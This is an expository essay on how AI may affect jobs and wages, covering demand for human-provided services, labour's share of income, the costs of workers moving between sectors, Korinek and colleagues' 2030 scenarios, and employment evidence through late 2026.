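Weavers, cabinetmakers and tailors once made up a large part of the workforce, but most of their trades have shrunk, which seems to contradict the theory that people want more hand-made things as they get richer. Imas replies that people in the nineteenth century were still too poor to pay extra for hand-made goods. A machine-made shirt met the basic need at a tiny fraction of the cost, so most households bought it. He expects spending to move back towards things made or provided by people once the basic product is cheap enough and incomes are high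 enough.

In a comment beneath Imas's essay, Trammell answers that if rising incomes moved spending to human work, this would already have happened. The rich have bought more human work than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend close to nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them other things to buy. An American with $40,000 a year does not spend it like someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income of the time. Similarly, the future middle class may not spend like today's billionaires.

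The comparison with the Middle Ages is imperfect, because a medieval lord had no factory-made alternative to the tailor or the minstrel. A billionaire today can buy almost anything that machines make and still hires a cook, so modern spending is better evidence of a real preference for human providers. But it does not answer Trammell's main point, because the billionaire, like the lord, cannot buy what AI has yet to invent.

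If Imas is right, and households in rich countries have passed the point where basic products are cheap, hand-made goods should be gaining a share of spending now. Neither economist offers figures that show such a recovery. Care and teaching have gained share, but until recently no machine could do that work, so their growth does not show whether people wanted a human provider or had no other choice.

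### Some jobs, many jobs and a high labour share

Some jobs will almost certainly survive because customers want a person. People spend more in total to watch human chess players than to watch computers, although the computers play far better. Trammell accepts this and doubts that anyone will ever pay more to watch robots play football than to watch humans play it.

Whether such jobs will employ many people depends largely on which ones are counted. Imas includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services, which employ nearly 50 million Americans, or a little under 30% of all jobs. Trammell's examples are mostly performers and athletes, who are a tiny fraction of the workforce. The 50 million figure covers everyone in those industries, including hospital billing clerks and dishwashers whom customers never meet. If customers wanted a person for only a third of the work, the count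 would drop to about 10% of jobs, unless that third expanded. It might well do so, since a teacher with no marking to do can spend more time with pupils, and parents may pay for that.

*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) measures how much 746 American occupations depend on dealing with people. Its index averages ten ratings from an official database, such as the importance of caring for others, negotiating and noticing how people feel. Occupations that score high also tend to score high on standard measures of exposure to AI (correlations of 0.40 to 0.54), but most of that link disappears once Wong accounts for how mentally demanding the work is. Nurses, primary school teachers and managers are highly exposed to AI and deal closely with people. Office clerks and paralegals are also highly exposed but deal with people much less closely. An exposure score alone therefore can't show which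 cognitive jobs have a relational part that might survive.

Wong argues that AI will never take over the relational part, because it learns from records and no record contains what a teacher senses when a pupil stops listening. Cameras and sensors could weaken this argument, which is about what machines can do. Imas's claim is about preference: customers will choose a person even when a machine is just as good. It is hard to tell which claim explains Wong's example of IKEA. After a chatbot took over about 47% of customer enquiries, the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, a service that brought in about €1.3 billion. Customers may have wanted a human designer, or AI may not yet have been good enough at designing rooms.

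Jobs that depend on who does them may also be harder to get. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier largely accepts Imas's prediction but expects people to find relational work through their connections. A displaced analyst with few contacts could then struggle to find work even if the sector were hiring.

Even a very large relational sector need not keep labour's share of income high. In Hubmer's data, education, health care, entertainment, hotels and restaurants, and other personal services made up about 32% of American consumer spending, and about 74% of that money went to labour. Suppose these figures stay the same while automation lowers labour's share to 5% in everything else. Labour's share of all spending is then

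0.32 × 0.74 + 0.68 × 0.05 ≈ 0.27

compared with an average of 58% in the data. At equal wages, about 87% of workers would have jobs in these services, so nearly everyone could work in the relational sector while labour's share of income fell by half. To keep it at 58%, people would have to spend about 77% of their money on these services instead of 32%. The income effects measured so far are much too small to produce a shift of that size, and a price effect could do so only if σ stayed well below 1 through a very large fall in other prices.

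Pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If total output tripled in this example and the number of workers stayed the same, average pay would rise by about 40%, while capital owners' income would grow more than fivefold.

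## How workers and wages move between sectors

Families can shift their spending from lawyers to nursing homes within a month, but a lawyer who wants to become a nurse needs years of training and a licence. The arithmetic linking spending, labour shares and wages gives the number of jobs a sector can support once everyone has adjusted, but it leaves out how long people are out of work in the meantime and what they earn afterwards. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that basic economic models leave this out too, by assuming that workers who lose tasks to AI move straight into other work, perhaps for lower pay.

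### Why jobs lag behind spending

Ten years of experience in contract law are worth a lot to a law firm but almost nothing to an electrical contractor. Licensing rules can delay a move even for someone who could already do the new work. Many growing employers, such as care homes and construction firms, need workers on site, and when a family moves for one person's job, another family member may have to give up theirs.

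Lower pay is another obstacle to changing sectors. The average employee in a business or financial occupation would take a 27% cut by moving to a job that pays the national average. People with savings may reasonably spend months looking for something closer to their old salary, especially if they expect their occupation to recover.

Employers are also slow to adjust. A hospital with more patients has to find the money for new posts, advertise them and train the people it hires. Employers with too many staff tend to lay some people off instead of cutting everyone's pay.

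### Changing occupation and changing sector

Hospitals employ programmers, and software companies employ cleaners. Workers can therefore change sector without changing occupation, or the other way round.

| Move | Sector | Occupation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer at a bank to programmer at a hospital | changes | stays the same | learning a new business |
| Programmer at a hospital to nurse at the same hospital | stays the same | changes | a degree and a licence |
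| Programmer at a bank to self-employed electrician | changes | changes | an apprenticeship, a licence and lower pay at first |

When a factory closed, its accountant could look for the same job at a hospital, while its machinists usually had to learn a new one. Cheap cognitive work could reverse this pattern. If a software company shrinks, its cleaners can do the same job in another building, but its programmers may find that hospitals and banks also need fewer programmers because of AI. Growth in health spending would then create few openings for the programmers unless they changed occupation.

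### What displaced workers have lost

Between 2010 and 2019, 22% of unemployed Americans found a job each month, according to the survey data that Korinek and colleagues use. At that rate, half would find one within about three months. Pay losses usually lasted much longer. Korinek and colleagues cite several studies in which displaced workers took new jobs that paid 10% to 20% less than their old ones, and people who changed occupation lost the most.

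The best-known of these studies, by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan in 1993, followed Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in the early 1980s. Five years later, they were still earning about a quarter less than if they had kept their jobs. Many had worked in heavy industry in a declining region, so professionals in a growing city might recover faster. But they also have more to lose, because more of their pay comes from specialised knowledge.

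An entire class of workers can wait decades to gain from a new technology. Autor and Thompson (2026) report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that factories wiped out the trades of handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815, and that working-class living standards in the Industrial Revolution took five decades to start rising.

### A model in which moving is costly

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, models this kind of transition in the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. The model divides workers into a cognitive group, with 62.4% of workers, and a group for everyone else, including builders, cooks, drivers and care assistants. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office occupations, and in the model AI affects only their tasks. This group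 is much broader than cognitive services in the usual sense, because it includes shop assistants and nurses.

Output depends on many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them. AI can help a person do a task or do it alone. When AI does it alone, the money that used to pay the worker goes to the owners of capital. Some of the lost tasks may be replaced by new ones for people. If workers could change groups freely, the number of jobs in other occupations would rise by roughly

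AI's share of all tasks × [automated part × (1 − new tasks per automated task) + (1 − σ) × assisted part × productivity gain]

In the middle scenario, AI takes part in 12% of all work in 2030. It does three quarters of that alone, one new task appears for every four it takes over, and the productivity gain is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57%. The formula gives

0.12 × (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.45) ≈ 7.4%

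Because the cognitive group is larger, the same number of people is only about 4.5% of its jobs.

This result depends little on how strongly consumers and firms respond to lower prices. Raising σ, which measures that response, from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the 7.4% only to about 6.1%. Spending would shift towards the tasks that become cheaper, but most of that spending would pay for AI rather than people. The forecast depends far more on how much work AI does alone, which is still hard to measure. In Anthropic's usage data, people delegate the whole task in about half of chatbot conversations and in about three quarters of uses through the API, which companies build into their own software.

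In the full model, workers have to search for jobs, and searching outside their own group is less effective. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job after unemployment changes group. From this, Korinek and colleagues calculate that searching outside one's group is 17% as effective as searching within it.

That average covers large differences between occupations. When unemployed sales and office workers find a job, the job is outside the cognitive group 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. The 17% figure would be about 9% for managers and professionals alone. Korinek and colleagues use 8% in the middle scenario and 4% in the extreme one, reasoning that moving gets harder when many people try it at once. Nobody can measure that effect yet, because AI has not displaced enough people.

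### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how hard it is for workers to move. Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each one is.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Part of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
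| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

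In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15.4% in a year, yet nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Electricians and care assistants earn a third more than they would without AI, because everything else has become more plentiful and few people have been able to move into these jobs. Workers as a whole gain almost nothing, because labour's 45% share of an economy that is 32% larger is about the same amount as 60% of the smaller one. Capital owners' income is 81% higher. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income, but Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers of that size in response to technological change.

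The speed of the change explains much of the unemployment. In the substantial scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, 2.5% of all workers have left cognitive jobs by 2030, and 1.8% have moved to other occupations. The extreme scenario's employment and unemployment rates imply that only a little over a third of those who left have found other work, while the rest are still searching.

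Cognitive workers lose either pay or jobs, depending on how quickly wages adjust. In the scenarios above, pay closes half the gap each year to the level at which everyone would find work. If pay adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6%, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, cognitive wages would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but unemployment would reach 24%. A small fall in professional salaries would therefore be weak evidence that professionals were doing well.

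Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. The typical respondent thought someone displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Together, the answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment down 4.2%.

### Robots, demand and differences between workers

Korinek and colleagues end their analysis at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. If robots could wire houses or lift patients, employers would need fewer people in other occupations, and most of the 34% wage gain in the extreme scenario could disappear. Displaced cognitive workers would also have fewer jobs to move into.

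The model also leaves out the fall in demand when unemployed people spend less, as in Citrini Research's scenario, and the boost to demand from building data centres.

The paper assumes that everyone within a group earns the same, so a programmer who becomes an electrician receives an experienced electrician's pay from the first day. The 10% to 20% losses in past studies suggest that this is too optimistic. The division into two groups also hides some difficult moves. Anthropic gives nursing as an example of work that displaced programmers might turn to, but the paper counts nurses as cognitive workers, so a programmer who spent years retraining as a nurse would not have changed groups.

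Some economists who read an early draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed, or that the extreme one was more of a thought experiment. The scenarios are most useful for showing that unemployment would become severe only if AI did most of its work alone, created few new tasks and spread faster than people could retrain.

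### Which tasks AI takes over

Two occupations can lose similar tasks to machines and fare very differently. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares what happened to accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost much of their routine work to computers after 1980.

| United States | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
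| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain why accounting clerks and inventory clerks fared differently by looking at which tasks were left for people to do. Software took over accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping and left them with problems that need specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so real pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so employment rose and real pay fell.

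The theory assumes that each worker must do all the tasks that remain in a job, so someone who can do the easy tasks but not the hardest one cannot be hired. Automating the hardest task therefore opens the occupation to more people, while automating an easy one lets workers who can do the hardest task spend more time on it.

Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. When an occupation's level of expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18% and its employment fell. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both jobs and pay.

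The pattern is statistically clear, but changes in expertise alone account for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. The expertise required of the average worker also rose little over the whole period, by about 3% of a standard deviation.

Demand may also explain part of the change in jobs. Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's work is elastic, but they acknowledge that companies may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. That would explain why accounting clerks lost jobs, but it would explain their higher pay only if the lowest-paid clerks were the ones who left. Online shopping created many warehouse jobs, so the number of inventory clerks may have grown as much because of customer demand as because the work became easier.

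Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* applies the theory to AI. Writing basic code is a minor task for senior software engineers but the main skill of junior ones. If AI writes it, senior engineers can concentrate on design and may earn more. Junior engineers' pay should fall, while more people without deep technical training could enter the field. In medicine, AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners take on work that only doctors do now, if licensing rules allow it.

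Early evidence on pay fits the theory. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks.

New kinds of work can also raise pay. About 60% of American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, people in new kinds of work earn more because few others have the necessary expertise. But these jobs usually don't go to the people who lost the old ones. Few displaced factory workers became programmers, and Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists whose diagnoses AI surpasses will become AI researchers.

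### Employment up to late 2026

American employers had 885,000 more people on their payrolls in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. That is an increase of only about half a percent. In November, payrolls fell by 6,000, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

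There was no sign during the slowdown that workers were moving from cognitive sectors to others. Employment changed little or not at all in every major industry in November, and unemployment was 4.0%, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). One month is too short to reveal a slow shift, but unemployment would probably be rising if something like the extreme scenario had already begun.

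Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reviewed the research up to June 2026 and judged the effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed. They found some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and on a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the transition to come later because most companies were still using AI lightly or not at all.

The main evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which tracks employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by roughly 15% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed much less than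 employment.

Autor and Thompson's theory predicts nearly the opposite, with lower pay and possibly more jobs for junior programmers. Wages that adjust slowly may explain the difference. If companies don't lower starting salaries, they hire fewer beginners, as in Korinek and colleagues' model. Salaries could still fall later, and new workers could enter the field.

Other causes could have hurt young workers. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which is easiest to do by not hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same company to rule out firm-wide problems, but a company can cut back on junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, describes the results only as consistent with an effect of AI. Brookings considers claims of harm to particular groups premature.

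Studies of the whole workforce have found less effect from AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) ran several tests and found little sign that workers exposed to AI were losing jobs faster than others. According to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*, Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings also found little effect in October 2025, and noted that the mix of occupations had begun to shift before ChatGPT.

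These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll study. If 2% of workers are young people in highly exposed jobs and their employment falls by 15%, total employment falls by only 0.3%, which is easy to miss in national data. People who never get a first job also don't appear in layoff counts. The evidence from 2025 is of little use for judging the effect of current AI agents.

### Jobs in data centres

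Some of the money that moves from professionals' salaries to AI pays for data centres, which employ very few people once they are running. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a typical large site for training AI costs $8.2 billion. Such a site employs between 50 and 150 people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 worth of buildings and equipment, so the same investment elsewhere would equip more than 11,000 workers.

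Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ about 10 million fewer people than it would have in other industries. He expects the lower demand for labour to hold down wages rather than leave 10 million more people unemployed.

Krugman's calculation depends on data centres taking money away from other investment. If companies finance data centres with additional savings or foreign capital, factories and shops lose less investment. The $700,000 figure is also an average, so an extra $700,000 of investment does not necessarily create one job. The count of 50 to 150 workers excludes people who make the equipment or whose jobs depend on using the AI.

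In Korinek and colleagues' results, AI's effect on wages depends heavily on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9.7% higher than without AI. If capital is much scarcer, as Krugman fears, they are 9.2% lower. If companies can get as much capital as they want without paying more for it, wages are 30% higher.

Data centres create many jobs while they are being built. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to them is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. But the new jobs are for electricians and builders rather than laid-off office workers, and many will end when companies stop adding sites.

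### Whether growing sectors can take in cognitive workers

Health and social care will probably keep hiring, because the population is ageing and much of the work is physical. In 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment there would grow by 8.4% between 2024 and 2034, faster than in any other sector. That is roughly 2 million jobs, or 200,000 a year. By comparison, cognitive occupations lose about 4 million jobs in three and a half years in the substantial scenario, or more than a million a year, and more than 6 million a year in the extreme one.

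The official projection is not based on scenarios like these, and care could grow faster than projected if people spent their savings from cheap cognitive services on it. But governments and insurers pay for much of this care, so they would have to raise their budgets first. If they also keep the fees they pay nursing homes low, the homes can't offer the higher wages needed to attract office workers.

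Employers also hire people to replace those who leave, which accounts for about 10 million hires a year in the non-cognitive half of Korinek and colleagues' model. Former office workers could fill some of these positions, but they would compete with the cooks, drivers and care assistants who usually take them. Everyone can find work only if the number of jobs outside cognitive occupations grows.

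Even when there are vacancies, workers need time to train for them. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so someone who left an office job in mid-2026 to start one would still be training in 2030. Care assistants need much less training, but their work is physically demanding and pays far less than most professions. Managers and professionals, who have moved to non-cognitive jobs less often than clerks, may find either move especially hard.

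An occupation can also shrink without its workers having to retrain, if employers don't replace people who retire. With careers of about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year. Cognitive employment falls by about 1.1% a year in the substantial scenario, so retirements could account for the whole decline if jobs disappeared where people were retiring. Most of the burden would fall on young people, who would have to choose other careers.

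Retirements alone would not be enough for a faster change. If cognitive services' share of workers fell from 30% to 12% over 20 years, as in the running example, employment there would shrink by about 4.5% a year. In the extreme scenario, it shrinks by almost 7% a year. Even with no new entrants, many workers would then have to leave mid-career, and most would need new skills before the growing sectors could hire them.
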